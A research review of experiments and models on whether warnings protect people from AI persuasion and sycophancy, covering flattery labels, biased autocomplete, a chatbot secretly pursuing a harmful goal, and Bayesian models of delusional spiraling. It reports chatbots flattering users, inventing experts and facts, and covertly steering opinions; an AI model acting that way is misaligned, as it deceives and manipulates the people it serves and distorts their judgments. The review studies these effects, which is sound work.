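A label doesn't explain why AI authorship might matter. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave readers that explanation in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, participants read a misleading ChatGPT article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich end up benefiting everyone, then rated how much they agreed with statements of that theory. The researchers call their explanation an inoculation, but it tried to discredit the source and didn't teach people to spot misleading techniques.

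In the first experiment, some people first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI picks up biases from its training data and sometimes makes false claims. They trusted AI-generated information less than people who hadn't read the passage, but the article's influence did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.60). Showing ChatGPT's notice ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.") after the article had no significant effect on trust or agreement.

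The second experiment used a longer passage and a more dishonest article. The passage warned that AI can invent experts and statistics, and that people with a hidden agenda use chatbots to produce misleading arguments. The article contained such inventions, including a fictitious professor whose research linked tax incentives to a 30% rise in innovation and patents. Trust fell again, and agreement with the article's claims also fell, but not significantly (*d* = 0.25, *p* = 0.071).

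Other participants read a 77-word correction after the article, saying that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and listing criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced agreement (*d* = 0.36), but was not significantly better than the advance passage. People who read both the advance passage and the correction did not differ significantly in agreement from people who had never read the misleading article.

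Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who saw only the advance passage knew too little economics to find the flaws in the article. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's account of counterarguing, since the passage gave readers a reason to object but not the objections themselves, which the correction supplied.

A warning also failed in experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays on public issues, some with an AI autocomplete that consistently favored one side. Opinions moved toward the AI's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and they moved even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of its suggestions. In one of the experiments, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they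 wrote and told others immediately afterward, but neither made a difference.

The strength of that warning is uncertain. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, team member Mor Naaman said the team had told people that the AI was going to be biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Whatever its strength, the warning had to overcome a strong impression that nothing was wrong, since about three-quarters of those who used the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

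### Why some warnings work and others don't

The warnings that worked differ from those that didn't in several ways at once. Some described a motive that people could be suspicious of, while others only identified the source or mentioned mistakes. They also differed in whether they came before a conversation or a fixed text, and whether they concerned factual claims or political opinions, where people can reasonably disagree. The table sorts the experiments, including several from earlier sections, by these differences.

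| Experiment | What people learned | Format | Subject | Less persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives and be one-sided | Conversation | Political opinions | Yes |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosed instructions | This chatbot has instructions to persuade | Conversation | Policy opinion | Yes |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label | The text is AI-generated | Conversation | Policy opinion | No |
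| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Conversation | Economic misconception | Yes |
| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to persuade you | Conversation | Conspiracy beliefs | Not detectably |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI wrote the message | Fixed text | Policy opinions | No |
| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | AI can be biased and wrong | Fixed text | Economic claims | No |
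| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | The same, and people use AI to mislead | Fixed text | Economic claims | Unclear |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The AI's suggestions are biased | Autocomplete | Political opinions | No |

Motive explains the pattern best. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested it most directly, because they kept the chatbot and the policy the same and found that only disclosing the instructions made people more resistant. This makes sense if most people don't regard AI authorship as a reason for doubt. A motive gives them one, because someone who wants to persuade may leave out the other side. (It is less obvious what a warning about flattery could name, since a flattering chatbot may have no client with something to sell.)

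Research on human and media sources supports the same conclusion. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied less on misinformation they had already read when its source was then discredited, for example by revealing a conflict of interest. Revealing a poor track record also worked, even though it doesn't expose a motive. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that telling people an AI could make mistakes reduced how much of its bias they picked up during a classification task. People sorting items one by one can act on that warning by comparing the AI's answer with the item in front of them, but readers of an article on economics have nothing similar to check.

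Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label failed in a conversation, whereas many of the older experiments that found resistance used speeches or essays that people couldn't answer. This difference matters less than it first appears, because conversation might also help a suspicious person, who can raise an objection and see how the chatbot deals with it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, looked at transcripts of a chatbot arguing with believers in conspiracy theories. Some of those who resisted told the chatbot that it was naive and believed whatever officials said. They had judged the AI as a source without any warning, and researchers who test warnings rarely ask people about such judgments.

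An autocomplete suggestion doesn't look like an argument, so a person who is on guard against arguments may not think to answer it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it, but the experiments couldn't show which. If people are partly persuading themselves, a warning about the AI's motives doesn't address that cause.

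Orchinik and Rand suspect that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political opinions. *Just the Facts* is consistent with this, since its warning failed when a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Someone who learns that a chatbot is trying to talk her out of a conspiracy theory still has to deal with its evidence. If the evidence is good, changing her mind is the right response whatever the chatbot's instructions were, so people who ignored the warning may have been judging the evidence well. But warnings can affect factual beliefs too, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found with theirs about party bias. A chatbot that is trying to persuade may still have its facts right, whereas people may take political hostility as a reason to doubt the facts themselves.

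## Warning people that an AI may be flattering them

A warning about persuasion puts people on guard against opinions they don't hold, but a flattering chatbot supports an opinion they already have, often about themselves. For example, someone who asks whether she was unfair to her roommate hopes to hear that she wasn't. To protect her, a warning has to make her doubt the answer she hoped for and was already half inclined to believe.

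### How flattery affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence, from three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. The strangers had blamed the person who posted, while GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the strangers. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

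Participants then rated how right they had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who received flattering replies gave ratings 2.07 and 1.55 points higher in the imagined disputes and 1.03 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make things better, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

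People still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

These differences overstate the effect of flattery alone, because the other chatbot disapproved of people. If flattery raised someone's rating by half a point and criticism lowered it by half a point, the measured difference would be a full point. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, and found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. It found that people who talk to a flattering AI get less out of talking to other people, and this result doesn't depend on a comparison with a critical chatbot.

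Flattery also affects opinions on broader topics. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which flattering chatbots made people hold more extreme attitudes with more confidence.

But an AI that flatters can still improve people's decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI used flattering language and gave more reasons for whatever people were leaning toward, but on average its advice moved them away from those leanings. The great majority of experts had failed to predict this. Making the AI more flattering weakened the benefit, and people did not prefer the more flattering versions.

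The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In many decisions, an AI can supply information the person lacks, which can outweigh the flattery, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account. Yet Schwardmann found the same pattern in moral and subjective decisions, so this difference in information can't be the full explanation. The flattering chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues was also instructed to take the person's side every time. If ordinary AI advice is useful despite some flattery, a warning that led people to ignore it altogether would do harm.

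### What warning labels changed

Ibrahim and colleagues tested labels in almost the same setting as the live chats about real conflicts. They recruited people who had been through one of four kinds of dispute, such as excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business. All 2,610 participants in the analysis discussed their dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of the three labels described in this report's opening section.

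The table gives the labels' effects compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the two outcomes that concern the dispute. A useful label would have a negative effect on "sure of being right" and a positive effect on "willing to repair."

| Label | Trust in the AI's integrity | AI seems objective | Sure of being right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
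| The chatbot is an AI | No significant effect | No significant effect | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| It may agree with you when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, plus harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two explicit labels lowered trust and perceived objectivity, and made people less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. No label significantly changed how sure people were that they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The notice that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect, although Ibrahim and colleagues point out that recent bills on social uses of AI focus on that kind of disclosure.

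A non-significant result can mean that a label has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for this by setting *d* = 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about. They would conclude that a label had no meaningful effect only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. Two of the six results pass this test: those for the plain AI notice and the label that mentioned harm, both on willingness to repair. The plain notice's interval for being right ends at 0.15, so that result is borderline. The other three intervals extend to between 0.17 and 0.20, so those results are inconclusive.

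This matters most for the explicit labels' effect on people's certainty that they were right. The estimates of that effect are −0.08 and −0.09, not much smaller than the statistically significant −0.11 for perceived objectivity. The trial therefore shows that the labels had a small effect on people's view of the chatbot, but it doesn't establish that their effect on people's view of themselves was smaller.

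The trial can't show what share of flattery's influence the labels removed, because every group talked to the flattering chatbot. The earlier live chats allow a rough guess. Judging by the width of the confidence interval there, flattery's effect on people's certainty was about 0.63 standard deviations. If the effect was the same in the label trial, the explicit labels removed about an eighth of it, and the data are compatible with anything up to about a third. The true share could be larger, because part of the 0.63 comes from the critical chatbot's criticism, which a label can't replace.

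Measured the same way, flattery reduced people's willingness to repair relationships by only about 0.26 standard deviations. With a threshold of 0.15, a label could undo half of that reduction and still count as having no meaningful effect.

An average could also hide a useful effect, because some participants had probably behaved well in their disputes and had no reason to lose confidence. If half the participants were at fault, and a label lowered their certainty by 0.18 standard deviations but didn't affect anyone else's, the average fall would be 0.09, which is what the strongest label produced. Ibrahim and colleagues had only each participant's own account, so they couldn't tell who was at fault.

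Warning labels have also had disappointing results in political discussions, where flattery makes people overconfident about what they know. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that labels did not reduce that overconfidence. Longer lessons may not solve the problem either. In *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained people in prompting and concluded that prompting and AI literacy alone may be insufficient.

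### Do people notice the flattery?

People recognize flattery fairly well when it isn't about them. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote AI replies to conflicts at work and in private life. The replies ranged from critical, through neutral and politely supportive, to glorifying the user. About 1,000 people read them and rated statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Their ratings rose with the intended level of flattery. They trusted the replies at both extremes less than those in between.

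People seem to be much worse at noticing flattery in their own conversations. Bo and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices fix faulty machine-learning models with a chatbot's help, and most did not notice that it was excessively flattering. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues in which users were unlikely to notice flattery as it happened. PsyPost reports that Rathje's team wrote of people's "blindness" to it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering chatbot "objective," "fair" or "honest."

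Someone who believes she was right has little reason to see agreement as flattery, because she would expect a fair judge to agree with her too. To recognize the flattery, she would already have to suspect that she was wrong. A stranger reading the same conversation doesn't have this problem. The type of flattery may also matter, since Yu and Rau wrote some replies to be effusive, and people may miss milder support even in somebody else's conversation.

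A clear label should help if the main obstacle is that people fail to notice flattery. In the label trial, however, even explicit labels lowered perceived objectivity by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Most people probably saw the banner and still thought their own chatbot was being reasonable. The trial is therefore a weak test of what would happen if people became convinced that a chatbot was flattering them.

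In one experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a human. People trusted the supposed human's integrity 1.09 points more on a seven-point scale, a large difference. But flattery made both groups about equally sure that they were right. Gallegos and colleagues found something similar with AI labels on political messages. These results support the idea that people can change their opinion of a source a lot without becoming harder to influence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person can trust an AI less than a human without believing that this particular AI is flattering her.

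The same gap appears without flattery. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for a helpful one. Yet it still persuaded them on 61% of the final trials where they disagreed with it, significantly more than chance. They had learned something from seeing how often it was wrong, as its success rate had fallen from 56% to 35% over the four earlier trials. They were also poor at working out why it was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

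### Why knowing about flattery may not be enough

Research on human flattery offers one explanation. In *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied compliments from marketers with an obvious motive, such as a clothing store that praised customers' taste. People consciously discounted the praise, but their initial favorable reaction to the store persisted and influenced their later behavior more than their critical judgment did. By analogy, a user who has been warned may correctly say that her chatbot is biased and still feel vindicated by it.

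The label trial fits this account. None of the labels made people feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which a warning aimed at people's reasoning doesn't change, but they did not test whether the feelings caused the change in judgment. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that a warm tone produces the effect. Whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt. If feelings are responsible, they probably come from having someone take one's side, which can happen in either tone.

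People may also accept a warning but think it applies only to others. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people agree that a message can sway others but doubt that it can sway them. For example, a user may believe that chatbots flatter insecure or vain people but that her own chatbot has understood her situation correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and compare it with health advice, which people tend to follow only once they feel personally at risk. They have no direct evidence for it, but it would be easy to collect some by asking people how much flattery affects them and how much it affects others, then checking whether a label changes only the second answer.

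A further explanation, from Ibrahim and colleagues, seems less convincing. They suggest that labels could give users a false sense that they understand the system, and so lead them to rely on it more. One of the two studies they cite for this is Puppart and Aru's Estonian experiment, but the lesson in that study did not make students rely on ChatGPT more. It did not significantly reduce their acceptance of wrong answers, and they rejected more of the right ones. Trust also fell in the label trial itself, whereas a false sense of understanding would more naturally have raised it.

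A warning may make people suspicious of flattery without helping them resist it. In Petty and Cacioppo's account, people prepare objections when they expect a message that opposes their views. A user whose chatbot agrees with her has no reason to do this. She would have to argue against herself, and she may not have the information to do so. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so a user who tries to ignore the praise has still spent eight turns going over her own side of the story.

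This explanation applies even to people who reason well. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, a mathematical model suggests that flattery can lead an ideally rational user to near-certainty in something false. For real people, the explanation suggests a different intervention. Before giving an opinion, a chatbot could ask the user to describe the quarrel in two sentences, as her roommate would. Unlike a banner, this would give her some of the objections she has no motive to look for.

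### Comparing flattery warnings with persuasion warnings

As the previous section described, a one-paragraph warning reduced a chatbot's political influence by between a quarter and a half, whereas labels had no significant effect on the influence of flattery. Part of this contrast arises because the experiments measured their results differently.

The two sets of results are fairly close when expressed in standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand's warnings had an effect of about 0.14 to 0.15, calculated from their reported statistics and assuming groups of equal size. The explicit flattery labels had an effect of about 0.08 or 0.09 on people's certainty of being right, with confidence intervals that extend up to 0.19 and 0.20. The difference between these estimates is well within the margin of error, so this evidence alone doesn't show that warnings protect people from persuasion but not from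 flattery.

Orchinik and Rand also had a more sensitive design. They recorded people's opinions before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people who started out with different views. Ibrahim and colleagues waited until after the chat to ask people how strongly they felt they were in the right. Their comparison therefore didn't account for starting differences, such as between a participant who had been furious with her sister for a year and one who had already apologized. Such differences can hide a small effect.

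Still, 0.08 may be a smaller share of flattery's influence than 0.15 is of persuasion's, and the confidence intervals in the label trial also allow a smaller effect or none. If the two kinds of warning do differ in effect, any of three reasons could explain it, since the experiments differed in all three ways at once. The political chatbots mostly argued against people's initial views, while the flattering chatbots agreed with them. The political warning described AI systems that may have motives, but the flattery labels described only a tendency to agree. The political conversations were about subjects such as zoning and the death penalty, while the others were about the participant's own conduct.

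More specific warnings might work better than general ones. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that flags manipulative replies as they appear, highlights the wording, names the tactic and explains what hidden aim it could serve. The early version could flag 17 tactics, including flattery. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. People who saw the flags moved 78% less toward that goal than people who saw none. They also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less reliable.

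Earlier interviews by Smith and colleagues suggest why the flags might have helped. One participant had sensed pressure from the chatbot but couldn't say how it worked, and the tags made this clearer. People rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, and many found it overwhelming. Flagging a particular sentence also makes it harder for people to think the warning is about somebody else.

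However, this experiment mainly tested the flags against persuasion. The chatbot had a hidden goal and used flattery as one way to reach it, and the flags disclosed both the goal and the tactics. With an ordinary flattering chatbot, there may be nothing to disclose except the developer's commercial interest in satisfied users who come back, which is a vaguer reason for suspicion than a secret plan to promote one decision. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people with the flags would have ignored good advice too.

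A better experiment would vary the chatbot's stance and the subject separately. People would give their opinion on zoning or on a quarrel of their own, then talk to a chatbot that agreed with them, disagreed with them or presented both sides. Some would see no warning, some a warning that the chatbot might be one-sided, and some a warning that also named a motive. Everyone would give their opinion again after the conversation. The both-sides chatbot would show what people would have thought without the flattery, which the label trial couldn't show.

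Each explanation predicts a different result. If people have no reason to argue with a chatbot that agrees with them, the same warning should work when the chatbot disagrees and fail when it agrees, even on zoning. If people are protecting their self-image, warnings should fail mainly for the personal quarrel. If the flattery labels failed because they gave no motive, adding one should make them work with a chatbot that agrees. Researchers could test whether people need help noticing flattery by adding a group that sees flags on particular replies. Another group could write down the other person's side of the quarrel first. Researchers would also need independent judges to decide who was at fault in the quarrels.

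Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose a warning has an effect of 0.15 standard deviations when a chatbot disagrees with people and none when it agrees. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 5,600 people, even with only four groups. Recording opinions before the conversation could roughly halve that number if people's earlier and later answers correlate at about 0.7.

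## What a fully informed and rational user can still be led to believe

Labels did little to make people doubt a flattering chatbot's judgment of their own quarrels, possibly because people reason badly about themselves. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) removes that factor by mathematically modeling a user who reasons perfectly. The model is meant to explain delusional spiraling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone dangerously sure of an outlandish belief. The Human Line Project, which documents such cases, has counted almost 300. Two of the best-known users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, kept spiraling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

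### One round of conversation

The model concerns a single yes-or-no fact, *H*, such as whether vaccines are safe. *H* = 1 means they are safe, which is true in the model, and *H* = 0 means they are dangerous. The user starts out undecided, at 50%, and talks with a bot for 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says they are dangerous 70% of the time.
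2. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's news stories. Each one points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. With probability *π*, the bot flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which tells her to revise it in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

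A story that suggests danger is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if vaccines are dangerous (3/5 of the time) as if they are safe (2/5), so by Bayes' rule each such story multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. One story moves an undecided user from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. She passes 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, once she has heard 12 more stories that suggest danger than stories that suggest safety (1.5 to the 12th power is about 130).

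A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial, so she gives every message this full weight. But the bot's replies depend on what she says, and what she says depends on its earlier replies. Suppose *π* is 0.5. While she is undecided, there is a 45% chance that the next reply will suggest danger. One such reply raises her belief in the danger to 60%, and because she now voices the worry more often, the chance of another rises to 50%. When she is 90% sure, it is 65%. A few early replies that happen to suggest danger can therefore make later ones more likely, even though the bot isn't designed to convince her of anything in particular.

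### What agreement is worth to an informed user

Chandra and colleagues also modeled an informed user, who knows that the bot may flatter her but doesn't know how often. She starts by treating every value of *π* as equally likely and learns about it from the replies. The following illustration simplifies their model by assuming she knows that *π* is 0.5.

Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous. If she is right, the bot agrees 80% of the time, because it always agrees in the half of cases where it flatters and agrees 60% of the time in the other half. If she is wrong, it still agrees 70% of the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies her odds by only 80/70, or 8/7, and she would need 35 agreeing replies in a row to reach 99%. A disagreement still divides her odds by 1.5, as it would if the bot never flattered, because flattering replies never disagree. One disagreement therefore cancels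 about three agreements.

The table extends this calculation to other bots, assuming in each case that the user knows exactly how the bot behaves.

| Bot | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Agreement multiplies her odds by | Agreeing replies needed to go from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 40% | 1.50 | 12 |
| Flatters half the time, reports only true facts | 72% | 52% | 1.38 | 15 |
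| Flatters half the time, may invent facts | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 35 |
| Always flatters, may invent facts | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | She never gets there |

The bot in the second row corresponds to what Chandra and colleagues call a factual sycophant, and resembles a chatbot that cites real sources but chooses them to please. It can't always find a fact that supports her, so its agreement is better evidence than agreement from a bot that invents facts. This limit also brings its rate of agreement closer to an impartial bot's, so she needs a longer conversation to notice that it is flattering her.

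### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. For naive users, the rate rose from nearly zero with an impartial bot to half with a bot that always flattered. In that case the replies contain no information, and the user ends up certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first. Restricting the bot to true facts lowered the rate, but even at a flattery level of *π* = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial bot.

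Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. At every level, it misled naive users less often than the flattering bot did.

Informing the user lowered the rate of false certainty at every level of flattery, but the rate stayed significantly above the baseline for an impartial bot when *π*, the probability that the bot flatters, was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined at 0.6 and above because a bot that flatters so often is easy to detect. When the bot could report only true facts, the informed user's rate was above the baseline from 0.2 upward, and this bot misled her more often than the one that could invent facts.

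These increases are statistically clear but small. According to PPC Land, the charts for informed users only go up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) re-ran the model with 50 rounds and a bot that makes things up. At *π* = 0.8, 44.5% of naive users ended up sure of the falsehood, while fewer than 0.2% of informed users did at any level of flattery.

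The low numbers have a mathematical explanation. In the illustration, the informed user wrongly says that vaccines are dangerous. The bot agrees 70% of the time, which multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 8/7, and disagrees 30% of the time, which multiplies them by 2/3. The average multiplier is exactly 1, so her odds start at 1 and stay at 1 on average. This means they can't reach 99 in more than one conversation in 99. In the full model, the same limit applies to the informed user's rate averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible, although her rate at a particular level can be higher.

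So the informed user is wrong about as rarely as someone who is "99% sure" ought to be. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the fact that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is fair for real rates, but the model's rates depend on numbers the researchers chose arbitrarily, including the strength of the evidence and the 99% threshold. The simulations are much more encouraging about a warning that people fully understood and used than the paper's title suggests.

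### The judge who knows the prosecutor's plan

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to a famous one in economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must then report the results honestly. The judge knows all this and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

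The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge can't tell these 60 apart, and she convicts them all because each is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and fully understands the prosecutor's strategy.

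Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average to the 30% she started with. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 of 100 cases and 0% sure in the other 40, which meets that requirement. The prosecutor gains by arranging the evidence so that, in those 60 cases, the judge is just sure enough to convict.

Listening to the prosecutor doesn't make the judge less accurate, though. She wrongly convicts 30 innocent defendants, but if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would have been wrong about the 30 guilty ones. Understanding his strategy protects her from doing worse than if she had ignored him, but she still lacks the evidence he chose not to collect. The same applies to a user who understands a flattering chatbot's strategy.

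The comparison is also loose because the prosecutor has a fixed goal, while the bots support whatever the user says. Nor can the prosecutor falsify or hide a result, whereas one bot invents facts and the other leaves out true ones.

### Whether an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how well real people can resist flattery. They argue that if someone who reasons perfectly is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that ordinary people are too. The upper bound holds only in a narrow sense. Nobody who starts with the same belief and sees only the same replies can be more accurate on average than a Bayesian who correctly understands the bot.

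But being accurate on average is different from being hard to mislead. Chandra and colleagues count how often users become certain of a falsehood. A stubborn user who ignores every reply never does, so she scores better than the ideal reasoner on this measure, though she never learns the truth either. The naive user, who has by far the worst results, calculates correctly but is wrong about what kind of bot she is talking to.

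The model also leaves out some protections that real people have. They can close the chat and ask a doctor, and they rarely start out undecided about whether they live in a false universe. A user who initially gave the falsehood a 1% chance would need 23 net messages to become 99% sure of it, compared with 12 for an undecided user. Because the model treats the fact as either true or false, its users also can't settle on a moderate or partly correct view.

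Other omissions make the model too optimistic. Its user has no desire to be told they are right, but Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's flattery and considered it acceptable or even desirable. Its user also receives new evidence in every round, whereas a real chatbot may keep rephrasing one argument and a person may count each version as a new one. The model can't show whether people do better or worse overall than its ideal user. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* adds that it also can't show how often real conversations follow the pattern it describes.

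Some evidence suggests that the feedback loop occurs in practice. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to real conversations that contained delusions. A model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted significantly better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user.

### People looking for a rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment on how real people handle selected evidence, based on a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them three more numbers, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all the numbers were even.

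Someone who guesses that the rule is "goes up by 2" and is then shown 8-10-12 will feel that she was right, though the numbers fit her guess and the real rule equally well. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if every example comes from a user's own guess and she doesn't realize it, she grows surer of that guess. They also show that, across many users, each guess remains as common as it was at the start.

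The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| How the chatbot chose numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and became slightly more confident. Another group used a chatbot whose instructions were to praise them and make them feel intelligent, and didn't mention numbers. In that group, 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples hurt people more than the praise did, and a warning about gushing compliments wouldn't have addressed that choice.

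Examples chosen to contradict the guess helped less than random ones, and their advantage over confirming examples in finding the rule was not statistically significant. Perhaps people change only the part of their guess that the example contradicts. Someone who sees 2-8-14 has to give up "goes up by 2," but can still believe in "even numbers in equal steps."

Most people who saw random examples still didn't find the rule. They mainly learned that their guess was wrong, which in real life would at least be a reason to keep looking. How much confidence they lost is somewhat uncertain, because 16.1% of this group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses were confirmed.

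The experiment tests the mathematical model only for the naive user, because Batista and Griffiths did not tell participants that the chatbot might choose examples to fit their guesses. Warning another group would show how much of the ideal user's protection real people can achieve. The puzzle suits this test better than a family quarrel would, because it has a correct answer. It is also an abstract game that took about five minutes, so people had little reason to defend their guesses.

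### What outside evidence would change

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user learns about the world only through the bot. If the informed user in the earlier illustration also read independent news stories of the same quality as the bot's evidence, each story would move her toward the truth about three times as far, on average, as a reply from the bot. A naive user who was already almost certain of the falsehood would need more than two such stories for every reply before her confidence in it began to fall, because seven in ten replies would support the falsehood and only six in ten stories would contradict it. Knowing about the flattery and having another source therefore help more together than either does alone.

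Two other models use different mathematics and reach broadly similar conclusions. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) picture belief as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for the truth and one for the delusion. Flattery deepens the valleys, but strong, authentic evidence can still push the ball out of the wrong one. However, the evidence in this model reaches the user through the chatbot, and it works less well if the chatbot picks facts to please her. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by the same researchers, criticizes earlier models for leaving out other people and adds a social network. In this model, a few well-connected members who learn the truth can bring the rest back to it. That result is partly due to the assumption that these members move steadily toward the truth whatever anyone else thinks.

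Other people help only if they know something the chatbot hasn't supplied. Konigsberg added a friend who talks with the user afterward and takes her reports at face value. At *π* = 0.8, the friend's belief in the truth ended up 9.8 percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial bot. It was still 9.4 points lower when the user was informed. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not the people around her.

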